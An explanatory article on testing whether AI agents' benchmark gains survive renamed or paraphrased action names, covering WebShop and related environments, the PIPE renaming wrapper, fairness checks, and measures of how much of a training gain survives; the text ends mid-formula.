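# Testing whether AI agents' benchmark gains survive renamed or paraphrased actions

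## Why a higher benchmark score can have two causes

AI agents are language models that work on a task over several steps, issuing an action and reading the result before issuing the next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a program that scores each attempt. Many researchers also train models on tasks from the same benchmark, and a trained model often scores several times as high as it did before training. The higher score can mean that the agent has become better at the tasks. It can also mean that the agent has learned the exact action names and formats the benchmark uses, and would fail if they changed. Renaming the actions without changing the tasks helps show how much of the gain comes from each cause.

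### One purchase in WebShop

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon and 12,087 shopping requests written by crowd workers. The shop is old for the field, but researchers still use it. *Depth Before Breadth*, a November 2026 paper on training agents, reports results on it.

A language model interacts with the shop through text. The prompt in *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) specifies that the model will receive a description of the current page and a list of available actions each round, and that it must respond with either `search[keywords]` or `click[value]`. The model can choose any keywords, but the value must be the label of a button on the page. An invalid action does nothing.

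The same prompt contains a worked example in which the agent is asked for a long-lasting 6.76-ounce bottle of the perfume L'eau d'Issey for less than $100. On the search page, the agent writes a short thought and then `search[l'eau d'issey 6.76 fl oz bottle price < 100.00]`. The environment parses this line, passes the words in brackets to the shop's search engine and returns a page listing ten products with their codes and prices. The agent then writes `click[B000VOHH8I]`, using the code of a spray that sells for $64.98. The product's page offers two sizes, so the agent writes `click[6.76 fl oz (pack of 1)]` and then `click[Buy Now]`, which ends the attempt.

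Then the environment computes a reward between 0 and 1. It counts how many of the requested attributes ("long lasting") and options (the size) the purchased product has, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides by the number of requirements checked. It then multiplies the result by a factor that falls when the purchase is the wrong kind of product. If the perfume request counts as one attribute, one option and one price limit, the purchase above earns 1, and an agent that doesn't choose the size earns two thirds. Papers report either the average reward times 100, called the task score, or the share of requests with a reward of exactly 1, called the success rate. The two can differ a lot for the same agent.

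The *agent* here is the language model. The *environment* is the program that contains the shop and the request, carries out the actions and returns the pages. The *interface* consists of the names, descriptions and formats that show the agent what actions exist and that it must use to call them. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its prompt and tools, parses its output and runs its actions.

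Researchers have designed different interfaces for WebShop. Yao and colleagues' paper calls the second action `choose`, while Liu and colleagues call it `click`. The prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) adds a third action, `think[content]`, for planning. Harnesses also differ, including in how they handle invalid outputs. In a household environment that is also part of AgentBench, Liu and colleagues replace an invalid output with the valid action whose wording is closest, so an error that wastes a turn in WebShop may carry no penalty there.

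### How training raises the score

The *base model* is the model before the training being evaluated, and the *gain* is the trained model's score minus the base model's score on the same interface. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had a WebShop task score of 7.2. Training raised the score to 70.8, a gain of 63.6 points.

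Zeng and colleagues used trajectory fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded runs of a stronger agent. GPT-4 worked through 1,485 requests from WebShop's training set, and they kept the 351 runs that earned a full reward. They added runs from five other environments, mixed in ordinary chat data, and trained the model to make the recorded responses more probable, word for word, given what GPT-4 had seen at that point. The responses include the thoughts and the choice of product, as well as the characters `click[`, which appear several times in a typical run.

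Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, without a recording to imitate. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) has the model make eight attempts at the same request. Each attempt scores 10 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for every invalid action. A standard method called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group average. If two of the eight succeed and no attempt loses points for invalid actions, the average is 2.5, so each success scores 7.5 above it and each failure 2.5 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, then makes the text of the better attempts more probable and that of the worse ones less so. This training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 7.8% to 66.1%. A variant that also compares single actions taken from the same page reached 75.2%.

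Gains of this size let small models overtake much larger ones. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted but not trained on the shop, succeeded on 35.9% of requests. A year later, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported 17.2% for Qwen3.5-397B, which was also not trained on the shop and is more than fifty times the size of the small Qwen model. Something in the training raises scores on this benchmark more than a great deal of general ability does, but the scores alone are not enough to identify it.

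Both kinds of training often use the same interface as the later test. The reinforcement learning runs above included 128 attempts in each of 150 rounds, or about 19,000 shopping trips, and buying something always required a click. The test used new requests but kept the action names from training.

### Two policies with the same score

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a policy, a rule that produces the text of the next action from the description of the environment, the task, the interface, and the observations so far. Two such policies could be equally good at shopping but choose action names differently. To press a button, the first finds the action whose description fits and writes whatever name the interface gives it, while the second writes `click` because that worked in training.

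Both policies write `click[Buy Now]` on the original interface. They receive the same pages, make the same next move, and end with the same purchase and the same reward. Their text matches GPT-4's equally well, so imitation training can't distinguish them, and reinforcement learning can't either because their rewards are equal. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that the training signal therefore doesn't push a model from the second policy towards the first. The benchmark score also doesn't show which policy a developer has ended up with, and adding more test requests through the same interface would not help.

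If `click` is renamed to `press` and nothing else changes, the first policy writes `press[Buy Now]` and completes the purchase, while the second writes `click[Buy Now]`, which the environment rejects. Gu and colleagues show a similar failure in a search for a men's dress shirt, where the valid actions are `find` and `press`. The agent writes `click[delft]`, receives a message that `click` is invalid and that it should use `press`, and then writes `click[xx-large]`. Tajdini and colleagues found that this kind of change cut the WebShop reward of AgentLM-7B, a smaller model from Zeng and colleagues' project, from 78.9 to 5.5.

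An *interface shortcut* is a learned habit that scores well only while particular names or formats stay the same. The term comes from older work on image and text classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under changed conditions. Their example was a network that seemed to tell stars from moons by shape but actually used their position in the picture. Moving the shapes exposed the shortcut, which new pictures with the same arrangement could not have done.

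An agent that always writes `click` can handle thousands of requests that weren't in its training data, but it can't do the same under another interface. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

Zeng and colleagues interpret their own gain more favourably, as a sign that training brought out an ability to act as an agent that the model already had, rather than overfitting it to the tasks. Their evidence is that untrained Llama 2 failed largely through elementary errors, such as invalid actions and endless repetition, and the trained models made far fewer of them. That may be right, but an agent will make fewer invalid actions whether it has learned to follow whatever format the prompt sets out or has learned to write `click[`. Like the score, the error counts do not show which of these the agent has learned.

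The argument establishes a possibility, but it does not show that trained agents have learned nothing else. A real model can combine the two policies. For example, an agent may have become a better shopper and come to depend on names in the same training, in which case renaming removes only part of its gain. The size of that part has to be measured, and it varies by model and environment. Gu and colleagues later made their own claims more cautious. Their February 2026 preprint stated that trajectory fine-tuning substantially amplifies the use of interface shortcuts. The abstract of the later conference version, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, says that this training "can amplify" reliance on the training interface and that the sharp falls occur "in several environments".

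### What renaming changes and what it leaves alone

A *renamed interface* is the same environment and tasks with only the action names changed. *Synonym renaming* replaces each name with a word of similar meaning, such as `press` for `click`. *Symbol renaming* replaces each name with a meaningless token such as `z2` but keeps the action's description, so the agent has to get the meaning from that. Several other tests also change wording or part of the set-up, but a bad result on them means something different.

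Paraphrasing the instruction changes what the customer says. The perfume request could become "find me a big bottle of L'eau d'Issey, 6.76 ounces, that doesn't fade, for under a hundred dollars", and the agent would still search and click. A fall in score would point to trouble understanding requests. This may be less of a problem in WebShop, because the crowd workers' requests used in training draw on a vocabulary of 9,036 words. The two action names never vary, so an agent can learn to handle varied requests while still depending on the exact names of its commands.

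Changing the task or the environment tests something broader than renaming actions does. Yao and colleagues tested their 2022 agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, which had different products and search engines but allowed the same two kinds of action. Their agent trained with imitation and reinforcement learning scored 65.9 on Amazon and 62.3 on eBay, compared with 62.4 in the simulated shop. This is good evidence that its skill did not depend on the simulation's catalogue. It doesn't show whether the skill depended on the action names, because those stayed the same.

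Testing on an entirely different benchmark has the opposite drawback, because everything changes at once. When Zeng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on agent runs alone, without the chat data, its combined score on the six training environments rose from 0.19 to 1.34 (on a scale where the average model gets 1), while its score on six unfamiliar ones fell from 0.38 to 0.09. Habits tied to the old interfaces could have caused that fall, but so could a loss of general ability, and the model's results on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding did drop by about two thirds. Renaming is easier to interpret because it changes less. The shop, the request and the right purchase stay the same.

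Leaked test questions are a separate problem. A leak means that the test items, or their answers, were in the model's training data. Suppose an agent had memorised that the right answer to the perfume request is product B000VOHH8I. Renaming `click` to `press` would not expose this if the agent could interpret the new name, because `press[B000VOHH8I]` buys the same bottle. Likewise, a check for leaks does not show whether an agent relies on particular action names. Zeng and colleagues checked their training data for leaks from the test sets and found no evidence of any, but this did not test reliance on the action names, which were the same in training and test by design.

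## Building a renamed version of a benchmark and checking that it is fair

A tester can rename a benchmark's actions without editing the benchmark by placing a wrapper, a small program, between the agent and the environment. The wrapper puts new names into the text the agent reads and restores the old ones in the calls the agent sends. Gu and colleagues use this method in PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), their February 2026 procedure. They applied it to six environments from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, another collection of text environments for training and testing agents.

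The procedure for renaming a benchmark is short, but several choices affect the scores. A careless renaming can also stop a capable agent from finishing a task, and a tester who missed the fault would wrongly conclude that the agent depended on the old names.

### The procedure

The tester begins by listing every identifier that the agent has to write exactly. WebShop has two, the AgentGym version of the household simulation ALFWorld has 13, and SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, has 26. Some identifiers contain others, which can cause errors when a program finds and replaces text. SciWorld has both `activate` and `deactivate`, so a program that replaced `activate` with `start` first would also turn `deactivate` into `destart`. Gu and colleagues' list avoids this by putting `deactivate` first.

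Next, the tester chooses replacements. PIPE uses two sets for each environment, one of synonyms and one of symbols. The table shows all the WebShop names and some of the ALFWorld ones.

| Environment | Original | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop in AgentGym | `search` | `find` | `z1` |
| | `click` | `press` | `z2` |
| WebShop in AgentBench | `search` | `query` | `z1` |
| | `click` | `select` | `z2` |
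| ALFWorld in AgentGym | `go to` | `navigate to` | `z1` |
| | `take` | `grab` | `z2` |
| | `open` | `unseal` | `z4` |
| | `heat` | `warm` | `z7` |
| | `inventory` | `bag` | `z10` |
| ALFWorld in AgentBench | `THOUGHT` | `THINK` | `z1` |
| | `ACTION` | `MOVE` | `z2` |

The wrapper then writes the new names into the first prompt and every later observation. AgentBench's WebShop prompt includes the worked example about the perfume, so each `click` in that example has to become `select`. The observations have to change too because the shop lists the available actions every round. An agent that read `select` in its instructions and `click` in the list could not tell which to use.

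When the agent writes `select[Buy Now]`, the wrapper changes it to `click[Buy Now]` and passes it to the environment, which returns the same page as in the original benchmark. A single setting turns the renaming on or off.

This translation should change only the command name, not the text in brackets. Suppose a customer wants press-on nails and the agent correctly writes `find[press-on nails]`. A wrapper that replaced every `press` with `click` would send the shop a search for "click-on nails", and the agent would lose points for the wrapper's mistake.

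The last decision is what to do when the agent uses an old name. In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues applied a strict rule under which the wrapper rejects the call, returns an error and leaves the environment unchanged. Because the error message can give the correct new name, as it did in the search for a dress shirt, a strict score reflects both how well the agent reads the new names in the prompt and how well it recovers from an error after missing them. Each rejected call also uses up one of a limited number of rounds.

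If the wrapper accepted both names, an agent that always wrote `click` would shop as well as before, so its score would not show whether it could use the new name. Accepting both is useful, however, for measuring how often an agent picks the old name when either would work. Gu and colleagues use this set-up to calculate their Interface Reliance measure.

A harness can also accept old names without the tester intending it. AgentBench's household environment automatically corrects invalid outputs, so the wrapper has to reject old names before that correction runs. Otherwise, an agent could write an old name and have the harness correct it.

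### Choosing the kind of change

Synonym renaming changes the least. The new name still explains what the tool does, so the agent can succeed without reading the description. The test is easier when more of the old name is kept. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite images, replaced only the first part of each tool's name, so that `compute_vegetation_mask` became `derive_vegetation_mask`. PIPE's synonyms for AgentGym's weather tools are similar, with 14 of the 19 new names starting with `fetch_`. An agent that has learned `get_snow_forecast` needs little flexibility to write `fetch_snow_forecast`.

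*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter approach that avoids shared keywords. It renames `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup`, and rejects `get_currency_rate` because a model could guess the function from "currency" and "rate". This makes the test stronger, but a name that differs more from the original can more easily change its meaning. The new name here adds "historical", for example, which isn't in the original.

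The effect of replacing names with symbols depends on how good the tool descriptions are. *Live API-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-step tool calling, replaced function names with numbered labels (`func_N`) and made the argument names uninformative too. Performance fell by about 3% on a set of tasks where each of some 1,200 tools had its own informative description. On two other sets, where the tools were generic and their descriptions harder to interpret, performance fell to nearly zero. A drop after this kind of renaming can therefore mean that the agent ignored the descriptions or that the descriptions were inadequate. If they were inadequate, relying on names is the only sensible strategy, and the drop is not an effect of training.

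Neutral numbered names are a tidier kind of symbol. For example, Tajdini and colleagues rename two tools for questions about religion, `religion.get_core_beliefs` and `religion.get_origin`, to `function_01` and `function_02`. They also number the arguments. The description of `function_02` still says that it retrieves a religion's origin and founder, so a model has enough information to choose it when asked who founded Buddhism. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a large test of single tool calls, these names lowered the scores of two untrained Qwen models by about two points each, from 63.7% to 61.5% and from 84.2% to 82.0%. On RoTBench, a smaller test with noisy tool names, the stronger model fell from 53.3% to 42.9% on the clean tasks, though there were only 105 of them.

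*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used the names `tool_00` to `tool_14` and points out that they all begin with the same token, so a model that has produced `tool_` still has to choose a tool. Numbered names can also hide mistakes. A model that writes `z12` instead of `z13` in SciWorld performs a different action without any warning, whereas misspelling `navigate to` produces an error.

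The form of the meaningless names may also affect scores. AgentLM-7B scored 2.4 on WebShop when Gu and colleagues used `z1` and `z2`, but 75.7 when Tajdini and colleagues ran it through an adapter that shows neutral numbered names. The two set-ups also gave different scores with the original names (55.2 and 78.9), so the choice of meaningless names may not explain the whole difference. Still, testers should be cautious about generalising from one set of symbols.

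Swapping names goes further by making them misleading. In WebShop, `click` would run a search and `search` would press a button. Tajdini and colleagues found that both AgentLM-7B and a version they had retrained to cope with renaming scored zero after the swap. Swapping tests whether an agent will follow a description that contradicts the name next to it. That is useful to know, but swapping is a poor way to detect habits learned from a benchmark, because models without those habits also rely on names. At one level of RoTBench, half the tasks have shuffled tool names and the other half have altered parameters. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 32.9% at that level, compared with 53.3% on the clean tasks. With neutral names, for which shuffling makes no difference, the corresponding scores were 43.3% and 42.9%.

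*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these changes separately on simple map and calculation tasks. It adds meaningless suffixes to tool names, has a language model paraphrase the names, or replaces them with random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`. It also uses a "semantic trap", which keeps a familiar name but changes the description to forbid using the tool. An agent that calls the tool anyway has followed the name instead of the instructions. This error is easier to interpret than one caused by a swap, because a trap doesn't require the agent to accept that a familiar word now means something else.

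A tester can also keep the names and paraphrase the descriptions. A drop in score would then suggest that the agent depends on how the descriptions are worded. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grouped rewritten tool and parameter descriptions with typos and reworded requests. This group of changes reduced accuracy by less than 5% across 21 models. An agent that chose its tools mostly by name would also do well on this test, so a good result doesn't show that the agent would do well if the tools were renamed.

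The paraphrase must remain accurate. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that making a tool's description false lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran and returned no error, so the agent had no sign that it had misunderstood. A careless paraphrase can do the same damage, so it also helps to change one thing at a time. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests new tool names, new descriptions and new argument names separately before combining them. It also never shows the model more than ten tools, so that a longer prompt can't account for the differences.

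### What can go wrong

Old names also appear outside the list of actions. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026), a study of how well a search system finds the right tool, gave every tool in the StableToolBench benchmark an opaque name and then hid the old names wherever they still appeared. There were 3,220 mentions in the documentation, between 610 and 723 in each set of usage examples, and six in the users' requests. Some brand names could remain, because the program hid ordinary-looking words only where the context made clear that they were names.

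An old name left in the prompt can bias the result in either direction. If a worked example still contains `click`, an agent that follows the example will use the old name and be penalized under the strict rule. If a stray sentence shows that `z2` used to be `click`, the agent gets a hint that the symbols were supposed to remove. The conversation history should show the agent its earlier calls as it wrote them, with the new names, not as the wrapper translated them.

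Replacing too much is also a problem. TextCraft is a text version of crafting in the game Minecraft, with three actions: `get`, `inventory` and `craft`. These are also ordinary English words, and PIPE's wrapper replaced them throughout the instructions. In the symbol version, the agent learns that it can "look-up the game z2 by z2", where `z2` stands for both a command and the place where the agent keeps its things. This sentence explains the command much less well than the original did, so the renaming has changed the description as well as the name. The effect seems to depend on the model. Untrained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored 42 with the original names, 43 with synonyms and 24 with symbols, while GPT-5-mini scored 95, 91 and 94.

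Renaming can also break parsers and scoring programs. Many harnesses check for a fixed pattern such as `click[` and would reject `z2[Buy Now]` before the wrapper could translate it. A scorer that compares the agent's call with a stored reference call needs the new names in that reference. Tajdini and colleagues found a related fault in the released checker of the Berkeley leaderboard. For a task with one tool, it compares the agent's call with the first tool on the list. If a tester adds another tool, the checker can reject the correct call and accept a call to the added tool. The researchers rewrote the checker to look up the tool by name. Benchmarks that score the final state, such as which product the agent bought, avoid this problem.

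Synonyms can also shift the meaning. PIPE renames `open` to `unseal` in ALFWorld, but unsealing something means breaking it open or removing a seal, which is an odd thing to do to a fridge or a drawer. Warming an apple is milder than heating it. *EO-Gym* renames `zoom` to `widen`, so an agent that wants a closer view could reasonably reject the tool and do badly even though it understood the new name.

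Finally, a renaming can leave the actions unchanged. As the table shows, the AgentBench version of ALFWorld changes only `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, the labels that introduce the agent's reasoning and its chosen action. The household commands, such as going to a desk or taking a mug, keep their names, so an agent could depend heavily on those names and still pass this test easily. In AgentGym, PIPE renames all 13 household commands, so only the AgentGym results for ALFWorld test whether an agent relies on the command names. The AgentGym version of Wordle, a word-guessing game, also leaves the actions unchanged and only replaces the label `Action:` with `Guess:`.

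Format labels are worth testing separately from tool names. Lv and colleagues changed the key that holds a tool's inputs from `arguments` to words such as `args` or `parameters`. Their trained agents still performed well, even though some did badly when the tool names changed. A good result on renamed labels is therefore not evidence that an agent can handle renamed tools.

### Checking the new version before using it

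Gu and colleagues had several people familiar with tool-using agents review each proposed synonym independently. The reviewers checked that the new word expressed the same intention, made the action neither easier nor harder to understand, and fitted the other names in the environment. Only replacements they agreed on went into the test. The procedure is reasonable, but `unseal` passed it. Reviewers who know the original command may find a synonym clearer than an agent would if it saw only the new word. A tester could ask an extra reviewer to read the renamed prompt without the original and explain what each action does.

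Xu and colleagues use language models for part of this work. One model writes each change, and an independent model checks that the change affects only one part of the input, the goal is the same, at least one route to success remains, and the task still runs. If a version fails any check, the first model writes a new one.

The tester should also run a scripted solution through the wrapper, because reading alone will not catch a faulty parser. For the perfume request in AgentBench's WebShop, the script would send a `query` for the bottle, then `select[B000VOHH8I]`, `select[6.76 fl oz (pack of 1)]` and `select[Buy Now]`. The environment should log exactly the same commands and return the same reward as in the original version. A second script with the old names should fail at its first step and leave the page unchanged. Together, the scripts need to use every identifier, because a task about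 inspecting a CD doesn't test whether `heat` works.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) built a similar check into *ToolRobustBench*. They ran the reference call for every candidate task and kept the task only if the tool returned the expected result. They also traced each failed attempt to the earliest point where it went wrong, and flagged failures that the change was not supposed to cause. This also works for renaming. If an agent uses all the new names correctly but starts buying the wrong products, the new version probably changes more than the names.

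A scripted solution proves that someone who already knows the mapping can finish the task, but not that an agent can work out the mapping from the prompt. To check that, the tester runs both versions with models that never had the training in question. If these models do about as well under the new names, the renamed interface is not much harder in itself. The most useful model to test is the trained agent's own base model, since it differs from the agent only in the training.

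This check can miss added difficulty when the base model scores close to zero. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 9.6 on AgentGym's WebShop before training and 9.4 and 9.7 under the two renamings. The renamed shop could be considerably harder for a competent agent, and this model's score would hardly change. A stronger untrained model can detect the added difficulty, although using one introduces other differences.

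### How models without the training did in PIPE

Gu and colleagues ran four untrained open models, two from the Gemma 3 family and two from Qwen3, on the original and renamed AgentGym environments. Averaged over the ten environments and both renamings, each model lost between 0.9 and 2.9 points. The agents trained on recorded runs lost much more in several environments, so the renaming alone doesn't explain those losses.

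Scores in individual environments vary much more than the averages. Gemma 3 4B scored 40 on the movie database with the original name and 75 with a symbol, while Qwen3-14B dropped from 75 to 60 on the weather tools under both renamings. Much of this variation is probably chance, because each of those environments has only 20 tasks, so a change of 15 points is three tasks. For a model that solves three quarters of them, the standard error of a single score is almost 10 points.

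The environments with 200 tasks are more informative. In ALFWorld, the synonyms changed the scores of the four open models by at most 2.5 points, so `unseal` and `warm` apparently did little harm. SciWorld, which has the longest list of commands to keep track of, looks slightly harder under new names. All four models lost between three and seven points with synonyms and between four and ten with symbols. In WebShop, Gemma 3 4B, which Gu and colleagues had not yet trained, fell sharply from 28.3 to 11.6 with synonyms and to 16.1 with symbols.

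For AgentBench, the controls are three OpenAI API models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The results don't include Llama 2, the base model of the AgentLM agents, so they can show whether the renamed tasks are generally manageable but not how much harder they became for that model. Most scores changed moderately, some up and some down, but a few changed a lot. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 21.5 to 6.9 when symbols replaced the action names in an environment where the agent operates a computer by typing commands. In Mind2Web, a test of actions on web pages, it scored 0 with the original names and 16.5 with synonyms. It is more likely that something about the original format had been blocking the model than that synonyms gave it a new ability.

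WebShop produced the most striking result. Both benchmarks include the shop, so the table gives the scores of the three API models in each.

| Model | AgentBench: original | Synonyms | Symbols | AgentGym: original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 15.1 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | 21.9 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

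In AgentBench, GPT-5-mini did almost as well with `query` and `select` as with the original names, but it scored almost nothing with the symbols `z1` and `z2`. Its average of 1.25 was equivalent to two and a half perfect purchases over 200 requests. Gu and colleagues summarise each model's change by averaging the two renamings, which gives a fall of about 18 points here and hides that nearly all of it came from the symbols. A tester should report the results for each renaming separately.

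In AgentGym, GPT-5-mini lost about two thirds of its score under both renamings. Gu and colleagues did not train the model, so their fine-tuning can't be responsible for the drop. OpenAI's own training may have included the shop, which has been public since 2022, but GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to have been tied to the old names. It handled the synonyms in AgentBench, and Gu and colleagues counted almost no attempts to use an old name in AgentGym.

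The symbol version can't be impossible either, because GPT-3.5 scored 50.5 on it. Several explanations remain. GPT-5-mini may have written its calls in a form that the parser accepted for words but rejected for symbols. It may have failed to connect the symbols with their descriptions, or stopped to ask a question when the harness expected an action. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out, because these explanations can't be told apart from the scores alone.

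The tester can start by sorting the failed attempts by whether they ended with rejected calls, no purchase, or the wrong product. If most contain rejected calls, the tester should read the exact text of those calls and feed a few of them to the parser by hand. The tester can also check that the full descriptions reached the model, and run the same requests with another set of symbols, such as `function_01` and `function_02`. If the model's performance recovers, the original symbols caused the problem.

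If a parser fault lowered GPT-5-mini's score with symbols, it could also have lowered the scores of the trained agents in the same environment, where three AgentLM models scored between 0 and 3.1. The whole column would then have to be rerun. If GPT-5-mini couldn't work with the symbols, its result is valid, but it shows that the symbol version is hard even for some models that Gu and colleagues never trained. The trained agents' low scores would then be weaker evidence of a shortcut than they appear, and the synonym results, where GPT-5-mini lost only two points, would be the better guide for that environment.

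## Calculating how much of a gain survives

To calculate how much of a trained agent's gain survives new names, the tester needs scores for both the agent and its base model on the original and renamed interfaces. The agent's scores alone are not enough, because part of any fall may come from the new interface being harder for any model, and part of the remaining score may come from tasks the model could already do before training.

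### The four scores

The tester runs both models on both versions of the benchmark, with the same tasks, harness and limit on rounds.

| | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | B0 | B1 |
| Trained model | T0 | T1 |

The gain that a paper normally reports is T0 − B0. The same training is worth T1 − B1 on the renamed interface. The *surviving share* is the second gain divided by the first:

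S = (T1 − B1) / (T0 − B0)

If S is 1, training helps as much under the new names as under the old ones. If S is 0, it doesn't help at all under the new names. Values in between mean that part of the gain transfers.

The *lost gain* expresses the same comparison in points:

L = (T0 − B0) − (T1 − B1)

Putting the four terms in a different order gives

L = (T0 − T1) − (B0 − B1)

The first bracket is now the trained model's *raw drop*, which is its score with the original names minus its score with the new ones. The second bracket is the base model's raw drop, and subtracting it from the first gives the lost gain. If the base model scores the same on both interfaces, the trained model's raw drop equals the lost gain.

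Economists call this design difference in differences. It assumes that if training had created no reliance on the old names, renaming would have lowered the trained model's score by as many points as it lowered the base model's.

Gu and colleagues report raw changes in score, not S or L, but their published scores are enough to calculate both. They subtract the renamed score from the original one when they introduce their method, but their results reverse the sign by subtracting the original score from the average of the two renamed ones. The drops below are positive when a score falls.

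### Three trained agents

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned several small open models on AgentGym's recorded runs and tested them before and after. The table shows three cases, with B1 and T1 averaged over synonyms and symbols. The figures are rounded after the calculation, so some last digits don't add up exactly.

| Model and environment | B0 | B1 | T0 | T1 | Original gain | Renamed gain | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
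| Qwen3-8B, SciWorld | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 | 26.1 | 10.3 | 15.8 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B, WebShop | 28.3 | 13.8 | 85.8 | 62.8 | 57.4 | 49.0 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 5.0 | −12.5 | 17.5 | −2.5 |

Qwen3-8B in SciWorld is an example of partial transfer. Training raised its score by 26.1 points with the original action names and by 10.3 with the new ones, so about two fifths of the gain survived. The trained model's score fell by 22.9 points when the actions were renamed, but the base model's also fell by 7.0, so reliance on the old names can account for at most about 16 points of the trained model's drop.

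For Gemma 3 4B in WebShop, S is 0.85 when the trained model's renamed score is compared with the base model's renamed score. Comparing it with the base model's original score instead would give (62.8 − 28.3) / 57.4, or 0.60, which would suggest that a good deal of what the model learned from training on WebShop depended on the names. The results differ because the base model's own score also fell by half under the new names.

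The higher figure, 0.85, may be too high. The base model may have lost points because of something the trained model had since learned to handle, such as the shop's general format. In that case, renaming should have lowered the trained model's score by less than 14.5 points for that reason, and subtracting the full amount hides some of the loss that came from relying on the names. The 0.60 figure is right if renaming adds no difficulty, and 0.85 is right if the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. When the two figures are this far apart, a tester should report both and state the assumption behind each.

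In ALFWorld, the ratio is misleading. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points with the original names, but with the new names the trained model scored 12.5 points below the base model. Dividing the second change by the first gives S = −2.5, which can't be read as the share of the gain that survived. The ratio is also unstable. If the trained model had solved six fewer of the 200 original tasks, its gain would have been 2 points instead of 5, and S would have been −6.25. The lost gain, which is the difference between the two changes, would have fallen only from 17.5 points to 14.5. In cases like this, the tester should report the difference rather than the ratio.

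### Why other measures give different answers

A simpler measure is the fraction of the trained model's score that remains, T1/T0. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a version of it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, as one of twelve measures of agent reliability. They run all the tasks normally, run them again with changes such as reordered data fields or renamed tool parameters, divide the second accuracy by the first, and cap the result at 1. Other papers report relative degradation, (T0 − T1)/T0, which is 1 minus the uncapped fraction.

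The next table adds two more of Gu and colleagues' agents to the three above.

| Model and environment | Raw drop | T1/T0 | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SciWorld | 22.9 | 0.73 | 15.8 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B, WebShop | 23.0 | 0.73 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 14.0 | 0.73 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SciWorld | 30.2 | 0.63 | 23.6 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B, SciWorld | 30.8 | 0.64 | 24.9 | 0.46 |

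The first three agents each kept 73% of their scores, a relative degradation of 27%, and the first two had almost the same raw drop. But one kept about two fifths of its gain, another kept most of its gain, and the third fell below its base model's score.

The fraction T1/T0 can't separate these cases because it includes what the base model could already do. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 with the new names before any training. Its T1/T0 would have been 62% if its whole gain had disappeared and 92% if the whole gain had survived. The actual value was 73%, which is closer to the bottom of that range. For Gemma 3 4B in WebShop, the range runs from 16% to 83%, so 73% is near the top.

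The two Gemma models in SciWorld show that S and L can also lead to different conclusions. Both models kept nearly the same fraction of their scores and lost similar numbers of points. But the larger model kept a bigger share of its gain, because it had gained 46.0 points from training and the smaller one only 33.9. L measures how many points were lost, and S measures that loss relative to the gain from training.

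The best measure depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether its agent will keep working after a supplier renames some tools can use T1/T0, which doesn't require the base model. T1/T0 is also the only option for many commercial models, because their developers haven't released a version from before the training. But it can't show whether training on the benchmark made a model rely on familiar names, because the model could have relied on them just as much beforehand.

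Before training, Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld score rose from 46.0 to 49.5 under the new names, a ratio of 1.08, which Rabanser and colleagues' formula would cap at 1. Even when renaming has no effect, chance pushes some ratios above 1 and others below it, so capping the high ones pulls the average over many models below 1. S has no cap, so improvements and declines can cancel out.

Unlike Interface Reliance, none of these measures shows which name an agent prefers when both work.

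### How large the error bars are

Gu and colleagues' result tables give single scores without error bars. For pass-or-fail tasks, anyone can work out an approximate error from the score and the number of tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the one that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

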